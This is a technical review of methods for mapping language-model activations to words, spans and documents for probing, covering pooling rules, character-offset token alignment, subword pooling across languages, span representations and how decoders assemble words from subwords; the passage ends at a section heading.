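# Matching the activations of language models to words, sentences and documents

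## Why analysing activations requires a mapping to words and sentences

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, such as the piece that comes next or one that its trainers have hidden. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them in many steps. Researchers study these vectors to find out what a model represents, such as the difference between nouns and verbs or between true and false statements. Their questions concern words, phrases, sentences and documents, but the vectors correspond to smaller and less regular pieces of text, so the analyst has to decide which vectors stand for which word or sentence.

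### What a model computes

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the pieces that the model processes as single items. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a special marker such as the one that opens the text. Each token starts out as a vector that depends on the token and, in some models, on its place in the text. The model's layers then process these vectors in turn, each layer computing a new vector, called an activation, at every token position. A text of T tokens in a model with L layers therefore yields a grid of L × T activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a passage of 400 tokens gives 12,800 vectors, none of which comes with a label such as "verb" or "second sentence".

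Within a layer, information moves between positions only through attention. For each position, attention computes a weighted sum of information from other positions, using weights that the model derives from the activations. The activation at "bank" can therefore differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans.

In an encoder model such as BERT, attention lets every position draw on the text before and after it. In a decoder model such as Llama, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model is trained to predict the next token. The first activation in a decoder is therefore the same whatever text follows, while the last can draw on the whole text.

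Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, a benchmark for ways of reading activations, measured the effect. Agarwal trained classifiers to recognise 17 properties of passages, such as academic tone and toxicity, from the activations of three decoder models. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers on the first position scored 0.50 and classifiers on the last position 0.76. (The benchmark also has an entry with the same formula as the first position and a score of 0.66, so the two implementations must differ somewhere. A score of 0.50 is what the architecture predicts when every passage opens with the same marker.)

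### Labels belong to linguistic units

Agarwal's classifiers are probes, and probing is the usual way to test what information activations carry. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes the procedure. The analyst freezes the model, runs it on a corpus with linguistic annotations and records the activations, then trains a small classifier to predict the annotations from them. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information the activations carry about the annotated property. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2019) used a linear classifier so that the result would depend more on the quality of the vectors than on the power of the classifier.

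Probes usually recover the property they test for. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 147 studies that probed for syntax and found that 85% recovered it, though they note that journals and conferences may favour positive results. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Belinkov and Glass cite a translation system in which the tense could be recovered from the sentence vectors about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

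Training a probe requires pairs of a vector and a label. The model produces vectors for tokens, but annotators label linguistic units. "Noun" is a label for a word, "company name" for a span (a run of words that counts as one unit), and "negative review" for a document. Copying a unit's label onto all its tokens can mislabel some of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The statement is true, but the words "The city of" are neither true nor false, so a probe trained on them with the label "true" would learn from mislabelled examples.

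### The mapping as three choices

A mapping is the rule that turns the activations of a text into one vector for a linguistic unit u. It consists of three choices: a set of token positions I(u), a layer ℓ, and a pooling function f that combines the activations at those positions. If h(ℓ, t) is the activation in layer ℓ at position t, then

vector(u) = f({h(ℓ, t) : t ∈ I(u)}).

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest case. Each text describes one colour, and I(u) contains every position except padding, the filler that makes the texts equal in length.

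The table lists the common pooling functions for a unit with n positions, whose activations in the chosen layer are h₁ to hₙ. The right-hand column shows the result of applying each function to the three activations h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (0, 6) and h₃ = (2, 0).

| Pooling | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | h₁ | (1, 0) |
| Last | hₙ | (2, 0) |
| Mean | (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n | (1, 2) |
| Max | the largest value in each coordinate | (2, 6) |
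| Learned attention | a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, with aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) | (0.14, 5.46) for q = (0, 0.5) |

In learned attention pooling, the analyst trains the vector q together with the probe. In the example, the products q·hᵢ are 0, 3 and 0, which give weights of about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05.

Suppose the second coordinate signals the property of interest. Only the middle token shows it, so first and last pooling lose it. Mean pooling keeps a third of it, and would keep a thirtieth if there were thirty tokens. Max pooling keeps all of it, but the result (2, 6) combines numbers from different tokens and matches no activation that the model computed. If the signal were −6, max pooling would return 0 and lose it too. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which averaging dilutes signals that only a few tokens carry and taking the maximum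 makes the result sensitive to outliers.

No pooling method has proved best in general. In Agarwal's benchmark, averaged over all properties and models, mean pooling scored 0.770, last-token pooling 0.764 and max pooling 0.748. Weighting tokens by the model's own attention, which needs no training, also scored 0.770. The highest score, 0.780, came from splitting the passage into four chunks, averaging each chunk, and then averaging the four results. This method is identical to mean pooling when the chunks are equally long, and nearly identical on passages of 300 to 500 tokens, the benchmark's usual length, so it is hard to attribute the higher score to the pooling rule.

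Other comparisons give conflicting results for max pooling. On texts about companies' environmental, social and governance record, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found last-token pooling best for the environmental task and max pooling best for the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in every case. But that study fitted the probe's direction to last-token activations and then used it to score every token, so the result shows that a direction fitted under one mapping may fail under another. For mean pooling, the study fitted a new direction, and the AUROC for sentiment improved by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant.

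Analysts usually choose a layer by training a probe on each one and keeping the layer where the probe does best. Among 56 studies of syntax that reported where probes did best, Graichen and colleagues found that the middle layers came up most often. The best layer can change with the position, so the choices of layer and position are not independent.

### One sentence and three sentences

Suppose the input is "The soup was cold." with the label "complaint", and the tokenizer keeps every word whole. The input then has five tokens, including the period, and the unit u is the whole input. I(u) is either all five positions or, in a decoder, just the last, whose activation can contain information from the other four. The analyst still has to choose a layer and a pooling function, but the resulting vector clearly represents the whole input. Much of the probing literature uses inputs of this kind,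 which may be why papers often describe the mapping in a single line.

The text "The soup was cold. The waiter apologised. Dessert made up for it." has fifteen tokens, and an annotator has labelled its three sentences "complaint", "apology" and "praise". An analyst who reads only the last token gets one vector, at position 15, for all three sentences. A probe on that vector can get at most one of the labels right, however much the model represents about each sentence.

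So the analyst has to divide the text into sentences. The second sentence covers positions 6 to 9, if the period counts as part of it. In a decoder, the activations at these positions can already contain information about the cold soup but not about the dessert. In an encoder, they can contain information about both. Running the model on the second sentence alone would exclude information from the other sentences, but running it on the third sentence alone would leave "it" with nothing to refer to. If the label belongs to the whole review, the analyst also has to choose whether to pool over all fifteen tokens at once or to make one vector per sentence and combine those.

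### How a wrong mapping hides a property

A probe that fails shows only that one particular vector lacks the property in a form the probe can use. Several experiments show that the model can still have the property.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. The models could answer at any length. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model may write that it is Hartford, an iconic city, and then continue. Earlier work had mostly probed the last generated token or the last token of the question. For Mistral-7b-instruct on a set of trivia questions, a probe on the last generated token reached an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the last token of the answer itself ("Hartford") reached 0.85. On mathematics questions, the scores were 0.74 and 0.92. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8b-instruct,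 where the probes reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the same trivia questions.

The better position has to be located first. Orgad and colleagues had a language model pick out the answer tokens. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a later study of the same signal, GPT-4o did this with about 97% accuracy. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to fixing any position in advance. Probing the final period works only if the model has carried the truth signal that far, and they see no good reason to assume it has. Their method treats a statement as a bag of activations with a single label. It finds the activations that best separate the classes, keeps high-scoring ones from the part of the statement that determines whether it is true ("Latvia" in the Riga example), and trains the final probe with those as its positive examples.

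In a second example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The models' accuracy was close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three counts. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, a linear probe on the last token of the word recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy. On the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy stayed below 80%. Probes on single tokens exceeded 90% in the early layers, but they predicted only the count within that token, which is an easier task. The drop between the word and the end of the prompt may well be real, since Datta and colleagues think that some of the information never reaches the last token. But the lower accuracy describes only that position, and the count was available a few tokens earlier.

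These results make the small differences between mean and last-token pooling less reassuring. Most reasonable mappings catch sentiment and academic tone because these spread over many tokens, but the position matters a great deal for the correctness of an answer, which depends on only a few. Analysts seldom know beforehand which kind of property they are studying, so the practical remedy is to test several positions. For probes of a model's preferences, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares positions around the point where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The best position differed between Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and averaging over the tokens of the task did visibly worse on Gemma, the only model on which it was tried. After such a search, the final score needs to come from fresh data, because the best of many noisy scores tends to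 be too high.

### Descriptions in words

Some newer methods don't need labels. They feed activations into a second language model, which describes them in ordinary words. Describing activations is a separate problem from mapping them to text. These methods still need the mapping, because someone has to choose which token position or layer to take activations from. Patchscopes and SelfIE use the activation of a single token, typically the last, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) uses the activations of all positions in one layer (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*).

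Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT with a Llama model on six sets of factual questions, and found average accuracies of 0.38 and 0.64 respectively. The number of positions cannot explain the whole gap, because LIT also trains the second model for the task. A model given only the original text, without activations, also scored 0.64. A fluent description is therefore weak evidence that the activation it was generated from held the information.

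### From one vector per word to subwords

Early work hardly needed a mapping. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their internal vector back in at the next step. One network received short sentences word by word and learned to predict the next word. Each step was a word, so each internal vector clearly corresponded to one word. When Elman grouped these vectors by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from other nouns. Another network received letters without spaces between the words. Its error in predicting the next letter fell within a word and rose at the start of the next, so the errors revealed word boundaries that the input did not mark.

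Later recurrent networks kept one state per word. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, took the state at an end-of-sentence symbol as the vector for the whole sentence. To estimate a word's importance, they deleted it and measured how far that vector moved.

Words stopped having exactly one vector each when developers began to split rare words into subwords, tokens that are only part of a word. Belinkov and colleagues, who studied recurrent translation systems, give the example of "shooting", which one tokenizer splits into "sho" and "oting". They found it "less trivial" to say which vector a part-of-speech label belongs to in such cases, and tried both the average of the pieces' vectors and the vector of the last piece.

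Transformers such as BERT and Llama also use subwords, and most of the early evidence about them comes from encoders. In Graichen and colleagues' review of 337 articles, 59% studied only models that use context on both sides, 28% studied only models that use earlier context, and 13% compared the two. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. A mapping that works for BERT, where every position can draw on the full text, may not work for a decoder, where each position can draw only on earlier text. Analysts of decoders commonly start from the last token of the input, as in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026), but when the label belongs to a single word, they need a position inside the text. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) runs the model on a complete sentence and reads every layer at the target word, taking the last subword if the tokenizer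 has split it.

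## Matching tokens to words and spans

To read activations at a word, an analyst needs to know which tokens belong to it. Word labels usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the words and their grammar, or from a tagging program such as spaCy. Both divide text differently from a tokenizer. English treebanks treat "didn't" as two words, "did" and "n't", because one is a verb and the other a negation. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from frequent character sequences in its training text, so it may well have a token for "didn", which contains "did" and part of "n't".

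### Alignment by character offsets

The most dependable method compares positions in the original text. A character offset is a position counted from the start of the text, beginning at 0, and the interval 8–11 contains characters 8, 9 and 10 but not 11. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model's tokenizer on the whole text and record where each token starts and ends. Record the same for each annotated word.
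2. Link each token to every word with which it shares at least one character. A token from a to b and a word from c to d share min(b, d) − max(a, c) characters, or none if the result is negative.
3. If a token has links to several words, resolve the conflict by a rule chosen in advance.
4. Drop tokens that stand for no text, such as the marker that opens the input and any padding.
5. Check that every word has a token, and inspect or exclude any word without one.

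Suppose a tokenizer divides the sentence "Dr. Lee didn't unfollow them." as shown in this table. The numbers in the last column are counts of shared characters.

| Token | Characters | Overlapping words |
|---|---|---|
| opening marker | none | none |
| "Dr" | 0–2 | "Dr." (2) |
| "." | 2–3 | "Dr." (1) |
| " Lee" | 3–7 | "Lee" (3) |
| " didn" | 7–12 | "did" (3), "n't" (1) |
| "'t" | 12–14 | "n't" (2) |
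| " un" | 14–17 | "unfollow" (2) |
| "follow" | 17–23 | "unfollow" (6) |
| " them" | 23–28 | "them" (4) |
| "." | 28–29 | "." (1) |

Most rows are unambiguous. "Dr." and "unfollow" each match two tokens, and the offsets distinguish the period in "Dr." from the one that ends the sentence. Only " didn" (7–12) causes a conflict, because it overlaps both "did" (8–11) and "n't" (11–14).

A majority rule assigns each token to the word with which it shares the most characters. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) uses this rule to align GPT-2 tokens with spaCy words. The program lists the word number for each character, using −1 for spaces. For each token, it takes the entries for the token's characters, ignores any −1 and picks the most common number. If "did" is word 2 and "n't" is word 3, the entries for the token " didn" are −1, 2, 2, 2, 3,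 so the token is assigned to word 2.

The analyst can instead keep both links, so that the token counts towards both words. *Better Neural Machine Translation by Extracting Linguistic Information from BERT* (2021) describes such many-to-many links for "hadn't", which spaCy and BERT's tokenizer divide at different places. A stricter rule discards any token that crosses a word boundary. *WSPAlign* (2023), a system that matches words between a text and its translation, keeps only tokens that lie inside word boundaries. This rule would discard " didn" and leave "did" without a token, which step 5 would detect. The analyst can also merge the two words into one unit, "didn't", and give up their separate labels.

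How much the rule matters depends on the pooling. If the last token represents the word, both the majority rule and the shared link use " didn" for "did" and "'t" for "n't". If the first token represents the word, the shared link gives both words the vector at " didn", and no probe can assign two different labels to one vector. With the mean, the shared link would take half of the vector for "n't" from a token that is mostly "did". Under any rule, the token " didn" contains the first letter of the negation, so a probe that detects negation at "did" may only have learned to recognise that token. Conflicts between token and word boundaries are rare in English outside contractions, and a study of nouns can exclude them, but a study of negation would lose much of its data.

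Some analysts search for tokens instead of comparing offsets. For *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), annotators labelled words and phrases in fiction, such as "Netherfield" and "in the house". The researchers ran BERT's tokenizer on each labelled phrase and looked for the same sequence of tokens in the tokenized chapter. This works only if a phrase produces the same tokens alone as it does in the text. With BERT it usually does, because the tokenizer separates words at spaces before splitting them further. A tokenizer that attaches the preceding space to a word would turn the name "Lee" into "Lee" when it stands alone but " Lee" inside a sentence, and the search would fail. If a phrase occurs several times in a chapter, finding the labelled occurrence also requires information about its position, which offsets provide directly.

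### Spaces, altered text, bytes and languages without spaces

A rule that requires tokens and words to have identical boundaries fails when a token includes a leading space. For example, the token " Lee" might start at character 3 and the word "Lee" at character 4. Counting shared characters avoids this problem. Tokens that consist only of spaces or line breaks overlap no word. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* gives these tokens their own tag, and *Grammatically-Guided Sparse Attention for Efficient and Interpretable Transformers* (2026) does the same for special markers.

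According to *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), character offsets alone are not enough, because tokenizers attach spaces to neighbouring tokens and can merge characters differently depending on the context. Its method tokenizes the text in pieces, each running from the end of one word to the end of the next, and records which word each token came from. It then compares the combined tokens with those of the full text, since the two can differ. But if the tokenizer reports offsets for the full text, the overlap rule handles both attached spaces and context-dependent merges, so tokenizing in pieces seems most useful when a tokenizer reports no offsets.

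Many tokenizers alter the text before they split it, for example by lowercasing it or removing accents. If a file stores the accent in "café" as a separate character, removing it makes every later offset wrong by one. Treebanks also alter text; the Penn Treebank writes an opening bracket as "-LRB-". All offsets therefore have to refer to the same version of the text. *CSD* (2026), a method for aligning two tokenizers, uses positions in the original text instead of adding up the lengths of decoded tokens.

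If the annotated text and the model's input differ, the analyst has to align the two strings first. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) does this with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The edits that achieve this minimum show which parts of the two strings correspond, so the analyst can transfer the word boundaries from the annotated text to the model's input.

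Tokenizers such as those of GPT-2 and Qwen work on bytes. An emoji usually takes four bytes, and the tokenizer may split them between two tokens, neither of which is a readable character. It is safest to give both tokens the offsets of the whole emoji. Because "é" is one character but two bytes, mixing byte and character counts makes offsets drift, just as removing an accent does.

Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so an annotator or a program has to mark the word boundaries. The Chinese phrase 研究生命起源, "to study the origin of life", consists of 研究 (study), 生命 (life) and 起源 (origin). A tokenizer whose vocabulary includes 研究生 (graduate student) might produce that token first, which covers "study" and half of "life". The majority rule would assign the token to "study" and leave "life" with only its second character. Such conflicts can occur anywhere in a Chinese text, but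 in English they occur mostly in contractions. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* defines a word as an unbroken run of non-space characters, which would make a whole Chinese clause one word. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues, 2023) excludes Chinese and Japanese from its tests because they lack spaces between words.

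### Pooling the pieces of a word

The word "unfollow" has two activations, at the tokens " un" and "follow", but only one label. An analyst can copy the label to both tokens and treat each as a separate example. *Grammatically-Guided Sparse Attention for Efficient and Interpretable Transformers* assigns spaCy's tags in this way. For a probe, this gives more weight to words with more tokens, and it labels the "ring" in "purring" as a verb. Most probing studies instead combine the activations of a word's tokens into one vector.

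The most detailed comparison of ways to do this is earlier work on encoder models. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, trained probes on mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two multilingual encoders, in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese and Korean. Fourteen morphological tasks asked for a grammatical feature of a word, such as its case or gender. The other tasks were parts of speech and named entities. The nine pooling rules were:

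- the first subword, the last subword, the last two joined together, and a learned mixture of the first and last
- the sum, the mean and the maximum
- learned attention, and a small recurrent network (an LSTM) that reads the subwords in order

The table gives some of the scores for mBERT in its sixth layer, in per cent.

| Task | First | Last | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish, case of nouns | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 |
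| Czech, gender of adjectives | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| English, form of verbs | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Arabic, case of nouns | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Korean, part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| English, part of speech | 95.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| English, named entities | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 |

The choice of subword matters most for morphology in languages that mark grammar with endings. Finnish "talossa" ("in the house") consists of "talo" (house) and the case ending "-ssa", so the ending tends to fall in the last subword. In an encoder, the activation at the first subword can also carry information about the ending, but the result for Finnish shows that it doesn't reliably do so. The gap between the first and last subwords was even wider in the lowest layers, where the last did up to eight times as well, and narrower in the higher layers. The choice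 made little difference for named entities.

Each morphological test contained only 200 sentences, so a gap of two points between the mean and the last subword could easily be chance, though a gap of 58 points could not. The tests also exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters in ordinary text, because the tokenizers split about 95% of the tested words. In ordinary text, mBERT's tokenizer splits 14.3% of English words and 67.3% of Finnish ones. Attention was the best rule for morphology on average, though its lead over several others was not significant. Part of that lead may come from a stronger probe, since attention nearly doubles the number of trained parameters, from about 40,000 to 77,000. It put the most weight on the last subword for more than 80% of words. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules, including the first and last subword.

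The last position can also be a poor choice. In another early study, *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020) probed a recurrent model that translates Finnish into English one character at a time. For parts of speech, a probe reached 94.80% on the mean of a word's character vectors and 88.16% on the vector of its last character, counting the separator after the word as that character. For the locative cases, which express place, the mean never exceeded 27.3%, but a probe reached 81.6% after Tang and colleagues passed the vectors in order through a recurrent network with random, untrained weights. The order of the characters, which the mean discards, seems to matter for recognising these endings.

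Belinkov and colleagues found that the last unit worked better than the mean for full morphological tags in German, Czech and Russian, by about 2 points for subwords and 1 to 4 points for characters. However, their vector for the last unit had the advantage of joining two states, one from a network that had read forwards to the end of the word and one from a network that had read backwards to its beginning. The last unit's vector in another architecture doesn't necessarily contain the same information.

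The risk grows when a classifier moves between languages. Agarwal and colleagues trained classifiers on XLM-RoBERTa with English examples to find words that report events, then tested them on other languages. They measured F1, which combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of true events that are found. On one Arabic dataset, using the first subword gave an F1 of 42.0, using the last gave 53.3, and using attention gave 58.0. On a Korean dataset, the first subword did better than the last, with 65.4 against 40.4.

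The proposed explanation is that the position of the useful part of a word varies between languages. The tokenizer splits English "attacked" into "attack" and "ed", but splits the Arabic word for "and he attacked" into "and" and "he attacked". Training and testing in the same language reduced the spread between pooling rules from 16 points to 2.5 for Arabic and from 25 to 3.3 for Korean. A classifier can adapt to nearly any consistent rule, but not to a rule that selects the stem in one language and an affix in another.

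In studies of decoders from 2025 and 2026, analysts commonly use the activation of a word's last subword, since only that one can draw on all the others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* does this throughout, but notes that it may not be the best choice for every model. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) does it by default. The first subword is hard to defend in a decoder, because " un" has the same activation in "unfollow" and "unhappy" after the same preceding text.

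The other common rule is to take the mean over the word's tokens. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared pooling rules on eight models and adopted the mean because its results varied least. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* also uses the mean. A single rule may not suit every model, since *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) found three distinct patterns of combining subwords among five model families.

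In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested pooling in decoders by replacing the activations of each word's tokens with one pooled vector partway through the computation, then letting the remaining layers run. The models had to name the term that fits a definition, and were tested only on items they had answered correctly without the intervention. In Llama3-8B, pooling a quarter of the way through the layers turned 94.57% of the correct answers wrong when the pooled vector was the last token's, and 5.87% when it was the mean. Both rules shorten the sequence equally, so the shortening cannot explain the difference. In Qwen-3B the losses were 17.89% and 8.59%, so last-token pooling does not fail this badly in every model.

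The experiment is evidence against treating the last subword as a full replacement for the word, especially in early layers. But it measures the information that later layers need, which can be more than a probe needs to predict a label. For a probe on a decoder, the last subword remains a reasonable default, and the mean of the subword activations is a useful check. It also helps to report results for whole and split words separately, because the average can be high even when the probe fails on split words.

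### From words to spans

A span such as "strawberry ice cream" also needs alignment and pooling. If the analyst already has offsets, alignment is easy, and the analyst takes every token that belongs to one of the span's words. In "I eat strawberry ice cream", the span covers words 2 to 4, counting from 0, or the interval 2–5 with the end excluded. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" in two, the token interval is 2–6.

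Tenney and colleagues turned this into a general method called edge probing. The probe receives one or two spans and predicts a label for the span or for the relation between the two. Given "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", for example, it should predict that the second span is the thing eaten. A span can be a word, a phrase or a name, and a pair of spans can be two mentions that may refer to the same person.

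The probe first computes a weighted sum of each token's activations across layers, e(t) = Σ γ(ℓ) h(ℓ, t), learning the weights γ for each task. It then reduces these vectors to a smaller size and uses learned attention to pool them into one vector per span. If the task has two spans, the probe joins their vectors end to end. A small neural network then predicts the label. Learning the layer weights raised F1 by 1 to 3 points on average compared with joining the bottom and top layers. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) uses the same method and reduces the token vectors to 256 numbers.

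The pooling covers only tokens inside the spans, so the probe can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the model has already encoded it in those tokens' activations. To measure how much context contributed, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on vectors that depend on the word alone. The context-dependent activations did much better than this baseline on syntactic tasks, but only a little better on semantic ones. Since the probe receives the correct spans as input, a high score doesn't show that the model has identified where a phrase begins and ends.

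*A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compares six ways of representing a span, using eight encoders and six tasks. In one task, a probe has to tell real phrases from random spans of the same length. Three of the methods pool over the whole span, using the mean, the maximum or learned attention. The other three use only the vectors at its end points. The simplest of these concatenates the first and last vectors into [e(i); e(j)], which is twice as long as either vector, and another concatenates their sum and difference.

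Methods that used a span's end points worked better for finding and labelling phrases, probably because the first or last word often shows the phrase's type. For instance, a prepositional phrase begins with a preposition. Methods that used the whole span worked better for deciding whether two mentions refer to the same thing, which can depend on a noun in the middle of the span. Maximum pooling was the most reliable across tasks.

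The choice of span representation had a large effect only when the encoder was frozen. When Toshniwal and colleagues labelled phrases with a frozen encoder, the mean scored more than 10 points below the best method. The gap shrank to less than 0.5 points when they trained the encoder along with the classifier. Probing always uses a frozen model, so training cannot make up for a poor span representation.

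Later studies often simplify the method. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) averages the tokens in each span and then averages the two spans. This loses the order of the spans, which is harmless when deciding whether two names refer to the same person but matters when the spans have different roles. In "Mary pushed John", the average is the same whether "Mary" or "John" is the first span, so a probe cannot give the two orders different labels. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (2025) represents each span by its first token, which would be a poor choice in a decoder.

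Nested spans share tokens. "The Bank of England" is an organisation, and "England" inside it is a place. A scheme that allows one label per token cannot record both, but edge probing can, because it treats each span as a separate example. The pooling method must still give the two spans different vectors. Both end in "England", so using only the last token's vector makes them identical, and a probe must get one of them wrong. Joining the vectors of the first and last tokens solves this because the spans begin at different tokens. Taking the mean over each span's tokens also solves it.

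A discontinuous span has a gap, like "picked … up" in "She picked the phone up". An interval from "picked" to "up" would include "the phone". Joining the activations at the end points doesn't help, because it gives the same result for "picked … up" as for "picked the phone up". The analyst can instead store the span as a set of positions and take the mean or learned attention over that set. If the span has only two parts, edge probing could also treat them as its two spans. The parts of an event can lie in different sentences, and the analyst then also has to link them across the document.

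### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Applying the same pooling rule to two models doesn't ensure a fair comparison. In the morphological test data of Ács and colleagues, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa tokenized only 58 of 2,800 words identically, and 51 of those were words that neither model split. The last subword of a word is therefore often a different piece of text in each model.

The choice of subword can change which model appears better. For the gender of French nouns, XLM-RoBERTa led by 93.3% to 88.3% when the probes used the first subword, but mBERT led by 96.7% to 93.5% when they used the last. With 200 test sentences, neither lead is very secure, but a researcher who tried only one rule would have reported a clear winner. The cause is more mechanical in Chinese, where XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer puts a special symbol at the start of each word. For 86.6% of Chinese words, this symbol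 is a token by itself, so the "first subword" contains no part of the word. On Chinese parts of speech, XLM-RoBERTa scored 2.7 points below mBERT with the first subword and matched it exactly with the last.

Testing only words that are single tokens introduces a different bias, because these words tend to be common and each model's vocabulary has a different set of them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* uses only such words because the activation of the whole word serves as the reference for the artificially split version. Aljaafari and colleagues kept only definitions whose answer was a single token, which left 11,948 test items for GPT-2 and 24,831 for Gemma-2B, so part of any difference between the two models may come from the words. A fair comparison requires words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, but its result is then weak evidence about rarer words.

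Another solution is to compare the models on the smallest stretches of text that both tokenizers mark off. *CSD* uses this approach to train one model on the predictions of another. Its program looks for shared start and end offsets in the two token sequences and excludes stretches that it cannot match, though their tokens remain in the input as context. Suppose a second tokenizer divides the example sentence into "Dr.", " Lee", " did", "n't", " unfollow", " them" and ".". The shared stretches are then "Dr.", " Lee", " didn't", " unfollow", " them" and the final period. The tokenizers share no boundary inside "didn't", so a comparison has to treat it as one unit. Two decoders have processed exactly the same characters by the end of each shared stretch, so its last token is a fairer point of comparison than the last token of a word that one tokenizer has cut differently.

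## How a model assembles a word from its pieces

The token "follow" enters a language model with the same vector whether or not " un" precedes it, so the model has to combine the two tokens to represent the meaning of "unfollow". Researchers call this process detokenization. Where and when it happens determines which activations can represent a word. An analyst who uses the last subword to represent a word assumes that the model has already combined the word's tokens there.

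In each layer of a transformer, attention is followed by a small neural network called an MLP, which processes each position separately and adds its own vector to the activation. In most accounts of detokenization, attention brings in the earlier subwords and the MLP combines them with the last one.

### When the whole word becomes readable

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for whole words in the activations of Llama-2-7B and three other decoders. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They ran the model on the split word with 100 tokens of preceding text, then compared the activation at the last piece with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. They counted the word as recovered if the vector for "cats" was the closest. In Llama-2-7B, recovery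 began to rise after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80% of words around layer 15. It succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2% of words. About 40% of misspelled words, which also break into unusual pieces, matched the correct word at the best layer.

Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no single starting vector to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for these. They took the activation at a word's last subword and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of the word the model was asked to repeat. With activations from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B repeated 64% of the words correctly. It failed on 22.6% of them whichever layer the activation came from.

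The new prompt doesn't contain the word, so a correct repetition is good evidence that the activation identifies it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to use a vector from a deeper layer as input. The two peaks, at layers 5 to 7 and at layer 15, come from different methods, so they don't show that the model assembles natural words sooner than artificially split ones.

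Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model recognises words or only common sequences of tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling the subwords of real words, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using the last subword's activation distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. It reached only 61% on the second-to-last subword, even though the tokens up to that point also often occur together. How well the activations separate words from nonwords therefore seems to depend on the word being complete.

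Two more results support the division of labour between attention and the MLP. In two-token words, the last token attended heavily to the one before it in the first two or three layers, after which the attention weight fell by up to 90%. Kaplan and colleagues then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, found in about 5% of layers. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The rebuilt word also affects the model's later predictions. When they split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals, accuracy was 88%. It fell to 74% after random removals and to 41% after they removed the outputs matching the country's name.

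### Losing the pieces

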